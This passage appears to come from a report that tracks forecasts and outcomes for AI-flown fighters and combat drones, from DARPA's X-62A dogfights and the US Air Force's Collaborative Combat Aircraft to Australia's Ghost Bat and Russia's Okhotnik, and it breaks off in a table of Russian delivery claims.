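DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme took smaller steps towards putting AI in a real fighter. Its plan in November 2020 was to start in simulation, move to small uncrewed aircraft, and reach full-size aircraft in 2023 (DARPA, 2020). Colonel Dan Javorsek, who had managed the AlphaDogfight Trials, considered the move out of the simulator the critical test. He said in The War Zone's *AI-Controlled F-16s Are Now Working As A Team In DARPA’s Virtual Dogfights* that earlier efforts had been "brittle", because software can come to rely on quirks of the simulator that a real aircraft does not share. Lockheed Martin's trouble with rounding errors had been a mild case of this.

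In the simulation phase, DARPA added a longer-range missile to the gun and had simulated F-16s fight as a team. Johns Hopkins APL then put the software on its own small uncrewed aircraft, where a mistake would cost little. DARPA first planned to use the L-39, a jet trainer, for the last phase, but instead used the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force has flown since the 1990s. Engineers can reprogram the X-62A's controls to imitate other aircraft. The pilots aboard can also disconnect experimental software, which made the jet unusually safe for testing software that nobody fully understood.

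The X-62A made 12 flights under AI control between 1 and 16 December 2022, according to AFRL's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Agents Successfully Pilot Fighter Jet* (2023). Some of the software came from DARPA's programme and some from AFRL. DARPA's software used simulated weapons against simulated adversaries, while AFRL's flew one-on-one engagements beyond visual range. AFRL therefore had software flying a fighter 17 months after the 2021 date it had missed. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who by then managed ACE, told DefenseScoop that there were no major problems, but that some results differed from the simulations.

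Engineers used these differences to improve the software. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told Copp that until you fly, "it's all guesswork". FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reported that the engineers retrained the software daily, changed the flight controls overnight and flew the new version the next morning. Sometimes they loaded changes while the jet waited at the runway, and the crew could switch between versions in the air. Over 21 flights between December 2022 and September 2023, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of software that the aircraft needed to fly safely.

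Such quick changes were possible largely because the X-62A carried two pilots who could take over. An operational drone has no such backup, so its engineers need to be surer of each version before take-off.

### Teaching the software not to break the aircraft

The 2020 programs had ignored the rules that keep pilots from colliding in training. That was harmless in a simulator, but DARPA could not allow it with people aboard. The ACE team wrote limits into the software's training and tests. The software had to avoid the ground and other aircraft, stay within the speeds and manoeuvres the jet could handle, follow combat training rules, and make sure its line of fire was clear.

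Hefron said that AI had consistently beaten human pilots in simulation, but that those simulations had no rules on how "not to break the airplane". His team added such rules before the live dogfights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. This seems inconsistent with the magazine's 2020 report that the winning program had to respect the F-16's structural limits, though Hefron may have had other simulations in mind. In either case, software that has learned to win by turning harder than the wings can bear needs some retraining.

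To Valpiani, trusting the software meant knowing that it would achieve the aim of a dogfight while obeying the same rules as people. A commander in war needs a broader kind of trust, because an enemy can still trick a program that always keeps a safe distance from a friendly F-16.

### The dogfights of September 2023

The X-62A flew against a crewed F-16 over Edwards Air Force Base in California in trials that lasted a couple of weeks. The software started with defense, moved on to attack, and finally flew head-on at the other jet. In some fights one aircraft started at a disadvantage, whereas the 2020 fights had started even.

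The jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, according to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second apart. This was still much more cautious than in the simulator, where Heron's program had sometimes passed its opponent at 100 feet. The safety pilots never had to switch the AI off during the dogfights.

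DARPA disclosed all this in April 2024 but would not say who won. Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024) reported that officials cited "national security reasons" and that Hefron said the question "doesn't necessarily capture the nuance" of the tests. He did say the software "performed well".

In December 2023 Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall said that DARPA had briefed him on combat between crewed and uncrewed fighters, and that "the AI wins routinely with the way they structured the test". It is not clear whether he meant the flights, the simulations or both. Five months later Copp reported that some versions of the software flown on the X-62A were already beating human pilots. These remarks make it likely that the software won some real dogfights, but without knowing the number of fights and the starting positions, nobody outside the programme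 can tell how good it was.

Kendall attributed the wins to speed. He said that a superb pilot needs a few tenths of a second to act, while the AI needs a microsecond, a millionth of a second. The microsecond figure is hard to take literally, because Lockheed Martin's agent in 2020 moved the controls 50 times a second, or once every 20,000 microseconds. That would still be at least ten times faster than the pilot, so his argument holds even though he exaggerated.

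On 2 May 2024 Kendall rode in the front seat of the X-62A for about an hour while the software flew it against another F-16. The jets passed within 1,000 feet of each other at more than 550 miles per hour, and he felt five times the force of gravity in the turns. The X-62A had made only about two dozen similar flights since the previous September. After landing, Kendall said he would trust the software to decide whether to fire, though he said people would always oversee the use of weapons. The flight was good evidence that the Air Force considered the software safe to ride with, but much weaker evidence about decisions to shoot, because neither jet fired a weapon.

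### How long it took, and who had been right

The delays below count calendar months:

| Event | After the August 2020 simulation win | After the July 2021 target |
|---|---|---|
| AI flies the X-62A, December 2022 | 28 months | 17 months |
| AI dogfights a crewed F-16, September 2023 | 37 months | 26 months |
| Kendall's flight, May 2024 | 45 months | 34 months |
| AI flies a modified standard F-16, July 2026 | 71 months | 60 months |

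Forecasts by the people running ACE did much better than AFRL's:

| Source | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA, November 2020 | Tests in full-size aircraft in 2023 | Correct, and the first flights came a month early |
| Johns Hopkins APL, April 2021 | An AI-flown L-39 meets real opponents in late 2023 and 2024 | Right about the time, wrong about the aircraft |
| Pentagon schedule reported by Janes | Live one-on-one dogfights in January–March 2023 | About six months late |

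DARPA gave itself about three years and planned an intermediate step with small aircraft, while AFRL's target left 13 months. DARPA's forecast was also easier to meet, because a test in a full-size aircraft did not have to include a human opponent. ACE also kept its funding, unlike the Air Force's MQ-X and the Navy's UCLASS.

The looser predictions of August 2020 are harder to judge. David Honey's claim that the tools were ready for weapons designers was premature, because designers could start experimenting in 2020 but had nothing ready to install. Engineers still had to teach the software its safety limits, and in April 2024 Valpiani said there was no way to certify an aircraft flown by machine learning as safe to fly, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*.

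Javorsek's ten-year estimate was far too pessimistic if he meant the first AI flight in a real F-16, which came 28 months later. If he meant a finished system in a combat jet, the estimate can't be judged yet.

Guy Snodgrass thought the AI that won in 2020 would soon have crashed in a real dogfight. The 2023 flights don't refute him, because DARPA spent three years changing the software before it flew against a real opponent. The work on structural limits somewhat supports him. Justin Mock's "There's a long way to go" also describes those three years well.

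The sceptics were therefore mostly right that the 2020 software was unfit for a real aircraft, but this did not mean that a real dogfight had to be ten years away.

### Combat beyond visual range

DARPA began planning the next programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), before ACE had flown a jet. In November 2022 it asked companies for software that could handle several aircraft fighting beyond visual range, DefenseScoop (2022) reported. The software would fly in F-16s under human supervision before moving to drones.

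At long range, the software may lack the complete information it had in 2020, and the situation may change before a missile arrives. DARPA's *AIR* lists the problems that earlier research had avoided: real sensors, larger battles, changing conditions and deception. AIR's researchers are building models that track their own uncertainty, and software that lets several aircraft coordinate when none of them has complete information.

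In April 2026, the X-62A's software used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept real aircraft 27 times in eight flights, according to D'Urso (2026), in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*. An infrared sensor finds a target by its heat but, unlike radar, does not measure distance directly, so the software had less information than the exact positions supplied in 2020. However, an intercept is only the approach, and an enemy who was jamming or running away would be harder to catch. The Air Force plans to add a radar next, according to Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*.

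The X-62A is a single aircraft, so the Air Force and DARPA are also converting standard F-16s under a programme called VENOM. The first three jets reached Eglin Air Force Base in Florida in 2024, according to The Aviationist's *DARPA Awards BAE Systems $4 Million*. *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026) reports that pilots began flight checks of the modified aircraft in June 2026 and that an AI program took control about a month later. The conversion kit does not change the F-16's core software, and the pilot can use a switch to hand control to the AI and take it back.

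These flights bring the software closer to the operational fleet, but the jets are still test aircraft with pilots in them, so they don't count as fielded. DARPA intends to move from flying one aircraft at a time to flying several together. By September 2026 AI was routinely flying mock dogfights, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*. But Valpiani, who had moved to DARPA to run AIR, said in DARPA (2026) that "many hard questions remain" about how well AI would perform in long-range combat and how far people could trust it. AFRL's Autonomy Capability Team 3, which had set the July 2021 date, still helps to run both AIR and VENOM.

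### What has reached aircraft on order

The clearest link between ACE and the Air Force's new loyal wingmen is the companies involved. Lockheed Martin and Shield AI both worked on ACE. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* lists them among the six suppliers chosen in June 2026 to compete to provide the wingmen's mission autonomy. In 2021, Shield AI bought Heron Systems, which had won the 2020 trials. Kendall also said that ACE's success helped persuade him to go ahead with the wingmen.

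The wingmen may not carry ACE's dogfighting software. Gray said that seeing ACE as a dogfighting programme "misses the point", because the dogfight was a hard problem for learning how to test AI in the air. The wingmen also may not need such elaborate software. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Air Force's director of force design has said one fighter pilot can control more drones than the service had thought, with less sophisticated autonomy.

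AIR's results may also come too late for the first wingmen. The Air Force plans to choose the wingmen's main software supplier by summer 2027, but one AIR contractor, STR, has work through 2028, according to Military Aerospace's *STR moves forward on DARPA AIR job to develop artificial intelligence* (2025). But the Air Force is buying the software separately from the aircraft, so it could add AIR's results to wingmen already in service.

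## American loyal wingmen: Valkyrie, Skyborg and Collaborative Combat Aircraft

While DARPA was teaching software to fly an F-16, the Air Force was looking for a much cheaper aircraft to put such software in. From about 2015, officials and manufacturers said that jet-powered wingmen would cost $2 million or $3 million each and that their software could reach units as soon as 2023. By December 2026 the cheapest of these aircraft cost at least twice that much, and no American combat unit had a wingman of any kind. The Air Force's current programme, Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), is on schedule so far, but that schedule dates from the 2020s, and the aircraft may cost about ten times what people forecast in the 2010s.

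### A wingman for $2 million

The XQ-58A Valkyrie came out of Low Cost Attritable Aircraft Technologies, an Air Force effort that began in 2014, according to TWZ's *XQ-58 Valkyrie Drone Family Has Grown To Five Variants*. The Pentagon calls an aircraft "attritable" if it is meant to return from its mission but is cheap enough to risk losing. The Air Force Research Laboratory wanted a demonstrator that could carry 500 pounds of weapons or sensors to a target 1,500 nautical miles away and return. It set a price limit of $3 million each for an order of up to 99 aircraft, and $2 million each for 100 or more.

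Kratos, a Californian company that makes jet-powered target drones, won the contract in 2016. It kept the design cheap partly by leaving out the landing gear. A rocket launched the Valkyrie from a stand, and the aircraft landed by parachute. TWZ reported that the company hoped to bring the price down to around $2 million. A Valkyrie would then have cost about as much as two of the AIM-120 missiles that American fighters carry.

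The Valkyrie first flew on 5 March 2019, for 76 minutes over Arizona. Rempfer (2019) wrote in *Air Force offers glimpse of new, stealthy combat drone during first flight* that future battlefields would have defended airspace, so the military would need new drones for air-to-air and air-to-ground combat. Two years later a Valkyrie opened its weapons bay in flight for the first time and released a small drone.

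The price forecast was too low. *MQ-58 Valkyrie Drones Now Cost $6M-$8M Each* (Trevithick, 2026) put the cost in November at three to four times the $2 million that Kratos had hoped for. That comparison is a bit unfair to the forecasters, because American consumer prices rose by roughly 40% between 2016 and 2026, and the $2 million target applied only to orders of 100 or more, which nobody placed. A fairer comparison is with AFRL's $3 million limit for smaller orders, which is about $4.2 million in today's money. A Valkyrie costs about one and a half to two times that adjusted limit. Some of the remaining gap may come from design changes, since Kratos now offers a version with landing gear.

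The low price therefore depended on an armed service wanting cheap wingmen in large numbers. AFRL could set a price for 100 aircraft, but it had no authority to equip squadrons with them, and the Air Force never placed the order.

### The Marine Corps buys in

The Marine Corps took more interest. The Navy ordered two Valkyries on a $15.5 million contract that also covered sensors, weapon payloads, flight operations and maintenance (Shephard, *US Navy orders Valkyrie drones for 'autonomous collaborative killer' project*). The Marines first flew a Valkyrie on 3 October 2023 at Eglin Air Force Base (U.S. Marine Corps, *Marine Corps XQ-58A Valkyrie completes first flight*, 2023). In January 2026 the Corps awarded Northrop Grumman and Kratos $231.5 million to develop its first loyal wingmen (DefenseScoop, *Marine Corps picks Northrop Grumman, Kratos team to build CCA drones*, 2026).

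The Marines asked for landing gear, which the original design had left out to save money. Colonel Scott Shadforth, who manages the work, said they wanted an aircraft that was "reusable at a higher rate", as Newdick (2026) reported in *First USMC MQ-58 Valkyrie CCA Drones To Arrive In 2029*. Crews have to collect a Valkyrie that lands by parachute and prepare it for another rocket launch, whereas one with wheels can land on a runway and fly again much sooner. Leaving out the gear made sense for an aircraft that might fly only a few times, but less sense for one that a squadron would use every week. Kratos says the new version will still be able to take off by rocket.

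The Marines' first use for the Valkyrie is electronic warfare, such as jamming enemy radar. Kratos announced in August 2026 that a Marine Valkyrie had demonstrated this in flight. Seapower Magazine's *USMC Valkyrie Demonstrates Beyond-Line-Of-Sight C2 in Flight at Test Range* (2026) indicates in its title that the controllers were beyond the aircraft's line of sight. Trevithick (2026) reported in *XQ-58 Valkyrie Drones With Built-In Landing Gear Are Now In Production* that the landing-gear version was in production by then, but that the programme had a crash that month.

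The 2029 arrival date that headlines give for Marine Valkyries is for prototypes, not aircraft for combat units. Shadforth aims to receive "deliverable prototypes" that summer, ideally for VMX-1, the squadron that tests new aircraft for the Marines and works out how to use them. According to Breaking Defense (2026), VMX-1 will begin operational testing in about 2029, and combat units will get the aircraft only after that. In April 2026 the Corps had not set up a formal programme to buy them. If the plan holds, the first combat unit will receive a Valkyrie more than ten years after the aircraft's first flight.

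A Marine official nonetheless told Breaking Defense that the change was "potentially as seismic" as the arrival of helicopters in the 1950s. Like many predictions from the 2010s, this one has no date and no observable test.

### Skyborg's 2023 date

Skyborg was an attempt to develop wingman software that the Air Force could move from one cheap drone to another. The software would handle flying and simple tactics. AFRL asked companies for ideas in March 2019 and hoped to have an early version in use as soon as 2023.

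Will Roper, the Air Force's acquisition chief until January 2021, was one of Skyborg's main supporters. In July 2020 the Air Force picked four companies to compete for up to $400 million of work on the program. That December it paid three of them, Boeing, General Atomics and Kratos, for prototypes that would begin test flights the following July.

Roper made his boldest claim of 2020 about the U-2 spy plane. On 15 December a program called ARTUµ helped to operate a U-2 during a simulated missile strike. The program and the pilot shared the radar, which the program used to look for enemy missile launchers and the pilot used to look for hostile aircraft. Roper announced that AI had commanded a US military system for the first time. This was true in a narrow sense, because the program decided how to divide the radar's time between the two jobs and the pilot could not overrule it. But a person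 flew the U-2 throughout, and the program managed only one sensor. The flight was good evidence that the Air Force would let software make some decisions, but it did not show that a wingman could be ready by 2023.

Skyborg's test flights went well. Its software first flew on 29 April 2021, ahead of the July tests, in Kratos's UTAP-22 Mako drone. The software obeyed navigation commands and stayed within the aircraft's limits and its permitted area. In June, engineers flew it in the MQ-20 Avenger, a larger jet drone from General Atomics. Within two months, the Air Force had shown that the same software could fly two quite different aircraft, which was one of Skyborg's main aims.

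The Air Force never fielded Skyborg and instead folded the work into CCA. In July 2023, AI software flew a Valkyrie for three hours in an AFRL project that had grown out of Skyborg. Units were supposed to receive an early version of Skyborg that year, but the flight was still an experiment.

AFRL could argue that "as soon as 2023" was too hedged to be a promise. If 2023 is treated as a firm date, the forecast failed. The 30% margin that Fye's team allowed would extend the deadline only to about mid-2025, and Skyborg's successor had still not reached an operational unit by December 2026.

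### How a pilot gives a CCA its orders

In March 2023 Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall told planners to assume a fleet of 1,000 CCAs. The number came from assigning two to each of 200 future fighters and two to each of 300 F-35s. The Air Force still intends to have about 1,000, of several types. The first group, called Increment 1, consists of General Atomics' FQ-42 Vengeance and Anduril's FQ-44 Fury. (The F stands for fighter and the Q for an uncrewed aircraft. Prototypes have a Y in front, as in YFQ-42A.)

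These aircraft should be able to fly themselves and carry out strikes, reconnaissance or jamming with little direction from the pilots they accompany, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. In an October 2025 demonstration over Nevada, an F-22 pilot used a cockpit tablet to direct an MQ-20 standing in for a CCA, according to the magazine's *F-22 Pilot Controls ‘CCA Surrogate’ Drone from Cockpit*.

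An F-22 pilot controlled an MQ-20 drone from the cockpit during a mock combat mission. The pilot chose a task on a tablet, a data link sent the order to the drone, and the drone's mission autonomy worked out how to carry it out. The Air Force expects the F-22 to be the first fighter to control CCAs, according to TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*.

The companies paid for the demonstration themselves, so they had good reason to choose a mission that would go well. An F-22 pilot has since controlled an FQ-44 from the cockpit, though the F-22, unlike the Apache, has no second crew member to operate the tablet. Rogoway (2026) reported in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* that the Air Force is still working out how pilots should control these aircraft and how ground crews should look after them.

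The Air Force calls CCAs "semi-autonomous". The pilot can leave the route, the spacing and much of the sensor work to the software, but must give permission to fire. Because a person makes that decision, CCAs do not need the extra approval in the Pentagon's 2012 directive. Before the YFQ-42A fired its first missile, test flights checked the link between aircraft and weapon and made sure that "operator commands were executed precisely", according to an Air Force release that Rogoway quoted.

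This arrangement depends on a working data link. If the enemy jams the link, a wingman that needs permission has to hold its fire, even if its software could fight on alone. The Air Force could reduce this problem with better links or by letting pilots approve a group of targets in advance. Greater autonomy would also help, but it would require more trust in the software than anyone has publicly demonstrated.

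### "Software sold separately"

Combat aircraft usually come with their maker's software, and only the maker can easily change it. The Air Force wanted to avoid this with CCA, so it is buying the mission autonomy software under separate contracts. It owns the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, a set of technical standards for how the software and the aircraft connect. In principle, any supplier that follows the standards can put its software into either the FQ-42 or the FQ-44, and the Air Force can replace the software without replacing the aircraft.

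One reason for this is that an airframe may stay in service for decades, whereas engineers changed the X-62A's software overnight. Another is that it keeps companies competing. Of the six suppliers in the pool, the Air Force gave first production options to Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI. They have six months to improve their programs before the Air Force decides who continues into a second six-month round. The Air Force says it will pay a supplier's full licence fee only if the software does what its users need, judged partly by their feedback.

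The arrangement continues Skyborg's idea of software that can move between aircraft. Its drawback is that nobody yet knows whose software will fly the first operational CCAs. The winning software must be good enough for operational use by the end of the second round, in summer 2027, when both manufacturers will have been producing aircraft for about a year.

### The record by December 2026

| Date | Event |
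|---|---|
| April 2024 | The Air Force chooses General Atomics and Anduril to build and test prototypes |
| August 2025 | The YFQ-42A flies for the first time |
| October 2025 | The YFQ-44A flies for the first time |
| April 2026 | A YFQ-42A crashes shortly after take-off in California |
| June 2026 | The Air Force awards production contracts to both companies |
| July 2026 | A YFQ-44A fires an AIM-120 missile |
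| September 2026 | The Air Force announces an aim of at least 500 aircraft by 2032 |
| November 2026 | A YFQ-42A fires an AIM-120 missile |

The production contracts came only ten months after the first flight of the YFQ-42A and eight months after that of the YFQ-44A. The Air Force had planned to decide on production in fiscal 2026, according to its *Air Force exercises two Collaborative Combat Aircraft option awards*. It met that date, and it says the contracts came four months ahead of schedule. No American fielding plan from the previous decade did as well, but the planners this time were looking only about two years ahead, the companies had already started work, and funding continued.

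The crash stopped YFQ-42A test flights for about six weeks, and they resumed in May after a software fix. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs the Air Force's fighter programmes, said the accident did not affect the decision to award contracts to two companies. Having two designs still makes such a setback less harmful, since the YFQ-44A can keep flying while engineers investigate a problem with the YFQ-42A. Trevithick (2026), in *USAF Orders Both General Atomics’ FQ-42 And Anduril’s FQ-44 Into Production*, made a similar argument about risk and added that the two designs differ enough to give the Air Force more options in combat.

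DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026) reported that the YFQ-44A fired a missile from under its wing, while the YFQ-42A fired one from an internal bay. An internal bay is stealthier but takes up space.

D'Urso (2026), in *YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time*, described the July launch as the start of live-fire testing. With that launch, the United States reached the air-to-air half of the "weapons test" milestone. Both missiles flew towards a digital target rather than a real aircraft. The tests showed that the drones could carry a missile, receive the launch command and release the missile safely, but they provided little evidence about whether a CCA could find a fighter that was trying to hide and get into position to shoot it down.

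### Has the Air Force fielded any?

As of December 2026, the Air Force has not fielded CCAs. It set up an Experimental Operations Unit at Nellis Air Force Base, Nevada, in 2025 to work out how squadrons should use them, but an experimental unit doesn't count as fielding. In July 2026, airmen flew the YFQ-44A from Creech Air Force Base, also in Nevada, to develop basic tactics and procedures. General Atomics announced in September that an FQ-42 had found a "new home" at Creech. Stassis (2026) reported in *General Atomics delivers FQ-42 Vengeance to Nevada air base* that the aircraft went there for test and evaluation, not to start an operational squadron.

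Even the June production contracts did not immediately order any aircraft. They cover the first three batches, but Helfrich said that the Air Force would order the first batch only once its fiscal 2027 budget was approved, according to DefenseScoop. In September, General Atomics was building aircraft with its own money while it waited for government funding. This shows that the company is confident of the orders, but it does not mean that any squadron has the aircraft.

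Every later date is a plan:

| Plan | Date |
|---|---|
| Choose the main supplier of mission autonomy | Summer 2027 |
| Buy more than 150 combat-capable aircraft | End of the decade |
| Have the first aircraft in operational service | Towards the end of the decade |
| Have at least 500 aircraft | 2032 |
| Have about 1,000 aircraft | No date |

If the Air Force meets its date for operational service, the first wingmen will arrive around the start of the 2018 roadmap's window for an armed wingman (2029 to 2042) and well after 2020, the date in the 2009 plan.

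Reports differ on the aim of 500 aircraft. Stassis reported that Air Force Secretary Troy Meink expected at least 500 autonomous aircraft in service by 2032, while Rogoway described an aim to buy at least 500 Increment 1 aircraft by then. Anyone scoring the forecast in 2032 could get a different answer from each version, because an aircraft can be bought one year and enter service the next, and because later types of CCA would count under Meink's wording but not under Rogoway's. Trevithick reported that the Air Force also wants 500 other drones to succeed its MQ-9 Reapers, and these drones could easily be added to the same total.

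The target is demanding but possible. If the Air Force has 150 aircraft at the end of 2029, it will need another 350 in three years, or about 117 a year. If it reaches 150 only at the end of 2030, it will need 175 a year. General Atomics says it is on track to deliver six a month, or 72 a year. If Anduril matched that rate, the two companies could build 144 a year, enough for the first schedule but not the second. Meeting the target also depends on Congress funding the aircraft and the software being ready.

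### What happened to the price

CCAs belong to a different price class from the aircraft that people predicted in the 2010s:

| Aircraft | Price forecast or goal | Price in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Valkyrie | $2 million each for 100 or more, $3 million for fewer | $6 million to $8 million |
| Increment 1 CCA | About $25 million to $30 million | Secret, but less than about $30 million |

Kendall wanted a CCA to cost around $25 million, according to Shephard's *Focus on economy over capability highlights the cost imperative for CCA success*. The Air Force's stated goal was a third of the price of an F-35, or about $30 million. Helfrich says the service is meeting or beating that goal, but the actual price is classified, so nobody outside the government can check.

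The Air Force asked Congress for $996.5 million to buy CCAs in the fiscal year that began in October 2026. If all the money went on aircraft, it would pay for 33 at $30 million each, and somewhat more if they are cheaper. Buying 150 aircraft would cost up to $4.5 billion, and 500 would cost up to $15 billion.

The price is higher partly because of what the aircraft must do. A single AIM-120 weighs around 350 pounds, so AFRL's original target of a 500-pound load left room for only one. The Air Force wants a CCA to work with its best fighters against a strong enemy, which requires a more capable aircraft than AFRL asked for in 2015. Forecasters in the 2010s were right that a wingman could be much cheaper than a crewed fighter, but they wrongly expected an air force to settle for the cheapest version that could fly the mission.

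A higher price also changes how commanders can use the aircraft. They might accept losing several $2 million drones to find an enemy radar, but they will probably be more careful with drones that cost about $25 million each. At that price, the Air Force would struggle to replace heavy losses in a long war. Kratos still sees the Valkyrie's lower price as its main advantage over the growing number of competing wingmen, according to Trevithick.

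### Is the autonomy ready for combat?

The Air Force describes both aircraft as ready for full-scale manufacturing and meeting "rigorous mission requirements". Its case is strongest if the first CCAs have fairly simple jobs. A wingman that flies ahead of an F-22, carries extra missiles and fires on command does not need software that makes better tactical decisions than an enemy pilot. Software had already handled harder flying in the X-62A by 2023, and the Air Force's director of force design has said less sophisticated autonomy may be enough. Buying aircraft early also gives squadrons time to learn how to use them, and engineers can improve the software later.

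The objection is that the Air Force is buying airframes before it knows what their software can do. It committed to production a year before it planned to choose a main supplier of mission autonomy. It requested $1.37 billion for CCA research and development in fiscal 2027, more than it requested to buy aircraft, so much work evidently remains. Trevithick called CCA "still a high-risk program" on the day the Air Force announced the contracts. If the software falls behind, the service could own dozens of aircraft that fly well but are of little use in combat.

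The two sides differ mainly on what a CCA will have to do by itself. There is decent evidence that it can carry and fire missiles on command, though this comes from planned tests without an enemy. There is much less evidence that it can hunt fighters when its data link is jammed and its sensors are giving poor information. Colonel James Valpiani's "many hard questions" about AI in long-range combat apply here because the AIM-120 is a long-range missile.

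Buying the software separately makes the gamble more reasonable than it would be for an ordinary fighter, because the Air Force can replace software that performs poorly. But if pilots are too busy to supervise their wingmen, or if the data links fail under jamming, the Air Force may have to change its tactics or equipment as well. Late software would also delay the first fielding, even if every aircraft arrived on time.

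Both aircraft will take part in the next test, an exercise called Emerald Flag in December 2026. The Air Force told DefenseScoop that it would release only limited details afterwards and would not say beforehand what results it wanted.

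## Combat drones in Australia, Russia, Turkey, China and Europe

The US Air Force is still waiting for its first operational wingmen, but two other countries seem to have jet-powered combat drones in service. China's air force apparently received the GJ-11 in 2025, and the Turkish company Baykar handed over its first three Kızılelmas on 19 November 2026. Australia plans to have ten aircraft ready by 2028. Russian officials promised deliveries from 2024 but have not yet confirmed any. Britain and France flew stealthy demonstrators in 2012 and 2013 but never built the planned successor, a combat drone.

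| Aircraft | Forecast | First flight | Weapons test | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MQ-28 Ghost Bat (Australia) | 2019: first flight in 2020 | February 2021 | Missile hit a target drone, December 2025 | In testing; service planned for 2028 |
| S-70 Okhotnik (Russia) | 2019: deliveries from 2025; 2020: deliveries from 2024 | August 2019 | Bomb drops by April 2021 | No confirmed deliveries |
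| GJ-11 (China) | No official date | November 2013 | Live strike, publicised in November 2026 | Probably in service since 2025 |
| Taranis (Britain) | 2010: first flight in 2011 | August 2013 | None | Ended as a demonstrator |
| nEUROn (France and five partners) | 2006: first flight in 2011 | December 2012 | Bomb drop, September 2015 | Still only a demonstrator |
| Anglo-French combat drone | 2016: demonstrators by 2025 | None | None | Abandoned before construction |
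| Kızılelma (Turkey) | Company target: first flight in 2023 | December 2022 | Missile hit a target jet, November 2025 | First three delivered |

Governments and manufacturers supply nearly all the evidence for these dates, and some of them are much more reliable than others.

### Australia

Boeing Australia showed a full-size model of its loyal wingman at the Avalon Airshow in February 2019 and planned to fly the real aircraft in 2020. In September 2020 it ran the engine for the first time and still hoped to fly before the end of the year. The aircraft, now called the MQ-28 Ghost Bat, took off on 27 February 2021.

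Boeing's aircraft first flew two months later than forecast. The forecast had looked about 22 months ahead, so the error was well within the 30% margin that Fye's team allowed. Few forecasts of the period were as accurate, but this one was easy to get right. Boeing was already developing the aircraft and controlled most of the work, and a first flight requires neither weapons nor mission autonomy.

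The date for entering service has moved much further. The Royal Australian Air Force (RAAF) at first planned to buy only three aircraft for a development programme. By 2023 the plan was for the drones to enter service in 2024–25, and the date is now 2028. The aircraft's role was also undecided for years. In July 2024 the assistant defence minister still described weapons as a future option, alongside reconnaissance and surveillance.

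Seventeen months later, on 8 December 2025, a Ghost Bat fired an AIM-120 missile at a Phoenix target drone and destroyed it. Arthur (2026), in *Australia prepares for next batch of ‘Ghost Bat’ warplane buddy drones*, described how three aircraft worked together. A crewed F/A-18F Super Hornet supplied the targeting data, and an E-7A Wedgetail, a radar plane with a large crew, provided command and control. The Ghost Bat adjusted its own course towards the target and sent corrections to the missile in flight. According to Boeing, the operator aboard the Wedgetail gave only four major commands: take off, patrol, intercept the target, and fire.

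The software worked out how to fly the aircraft to carry out each command. But a crewed fighter tracked the target and a person gave permission to shoot, so the test provides little evidence about whether a Ghost Bat could find an enemy by itself. The test was still more complete than the American tests of 2026, in which the missiles flew towards a digital target, and it took place seven months before the first of them.

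In June 2026 the US Pacific Air Forces announced that the Ghost Bat would fly in Valiant Shield, a large American-led exercise, to refine tactics and assess how much it added to other forces (D'Urso, 2026, *MQ-28 Ghost Bat to Take Part in Exercise Valiant Shield 2026*). Boeing called it the "first and only" collaborative combat aircraft to deploy to a multinational joint operational exercise (Australian Defence Magazine, 2026, *Boeing Ghost Bat participates in US exercise*). An exercise is closer to operational use than testing on a range, but the RAAF had not yet declared any unit ready.

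The MQ-28 Ghost Bat dropped its first bomb later in the year, as Scanlon (2026) reported on 1 December in *Boeing’s MQ-28 Ghost Bat drops its first bomb in strike test*. It was a Small Diameter Bomb, a low-cost precision weapon, according to Australian Aviation's *Ghost Bat executes first successful air-to-ground bomb attack* (2026).

The plan for 2028 leaves little time for delays. The RAAF has eight Block 1 aircraft, which Boeing considers test aircraft and intends to retire. The ten operational aircraft have to come from the three ordered in February 2024 and the seven ordered in December 2025. One of those seven is the first Block 3, a larger version that can carry weapons internally, and Boeing does not plan to start building it until 2027. A new factory in Toowoomba, Queensland, is also due to open that year. If the Block 3 is late, the RAAF could still introduce the aircraft in 2028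 with the other nine.

The forecast about price looks more doubtful. Australia wants a Ghost Bat to cost 10% as much as a crewed combat aircraft, and Arthur reported that Boeing thinks it can do this. Compared with an F-35, that would be roughly $9 million. The December 2025 order was US$534 million for seven aircraft, or about $76 million each. This is not a fair unit price, because the order is very small and includes the first example of a new version. But the gap is very large, and the Valkyrie's price rose well above its target even without starting so far from it.

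Australian statements about what has already happened are fairly trustworthy, because the government publishes its contracts and American forces have flown with the aircraft. The forecast service dates have been about three or four years too early.

### Russia

The S-70 Okhotnik ("Hunter") is a flying wing that weighs about 20 tonnes, as much as a loaded crewed fighter. It first flew on 3 August 2019. Later that month, Deputy Prime Minister Yury Borisov's office forecast that most of the flight tests, including those with weapons, would take place in 2023 and 2024, and that deliveries to the Russian Aerospace Forces would begin in 2025, according to Interfax's *Delivery of serial Okhotnik heavy attack drones to Aerospace Forces to begin*.

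This was a cautious schedule for a complicated aircraft, but it lasted less than a year. TASS's *Russia to start serial deliveries of latest heavy strike drone in 2024* reported that in August 2020 Yuri Slyusar, the head of the United Aircraft Corporation, told President Vladimir Putin that deliveries would begin in 2024. He attributed the change to a Defence Ministry order to speed up and did not mention any progress in testing.

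Officials then kept to the new date for more than three years:

| Date of statement | What officials said |
|---|---|
| August 2019 | Deliveries begin in 2025 |
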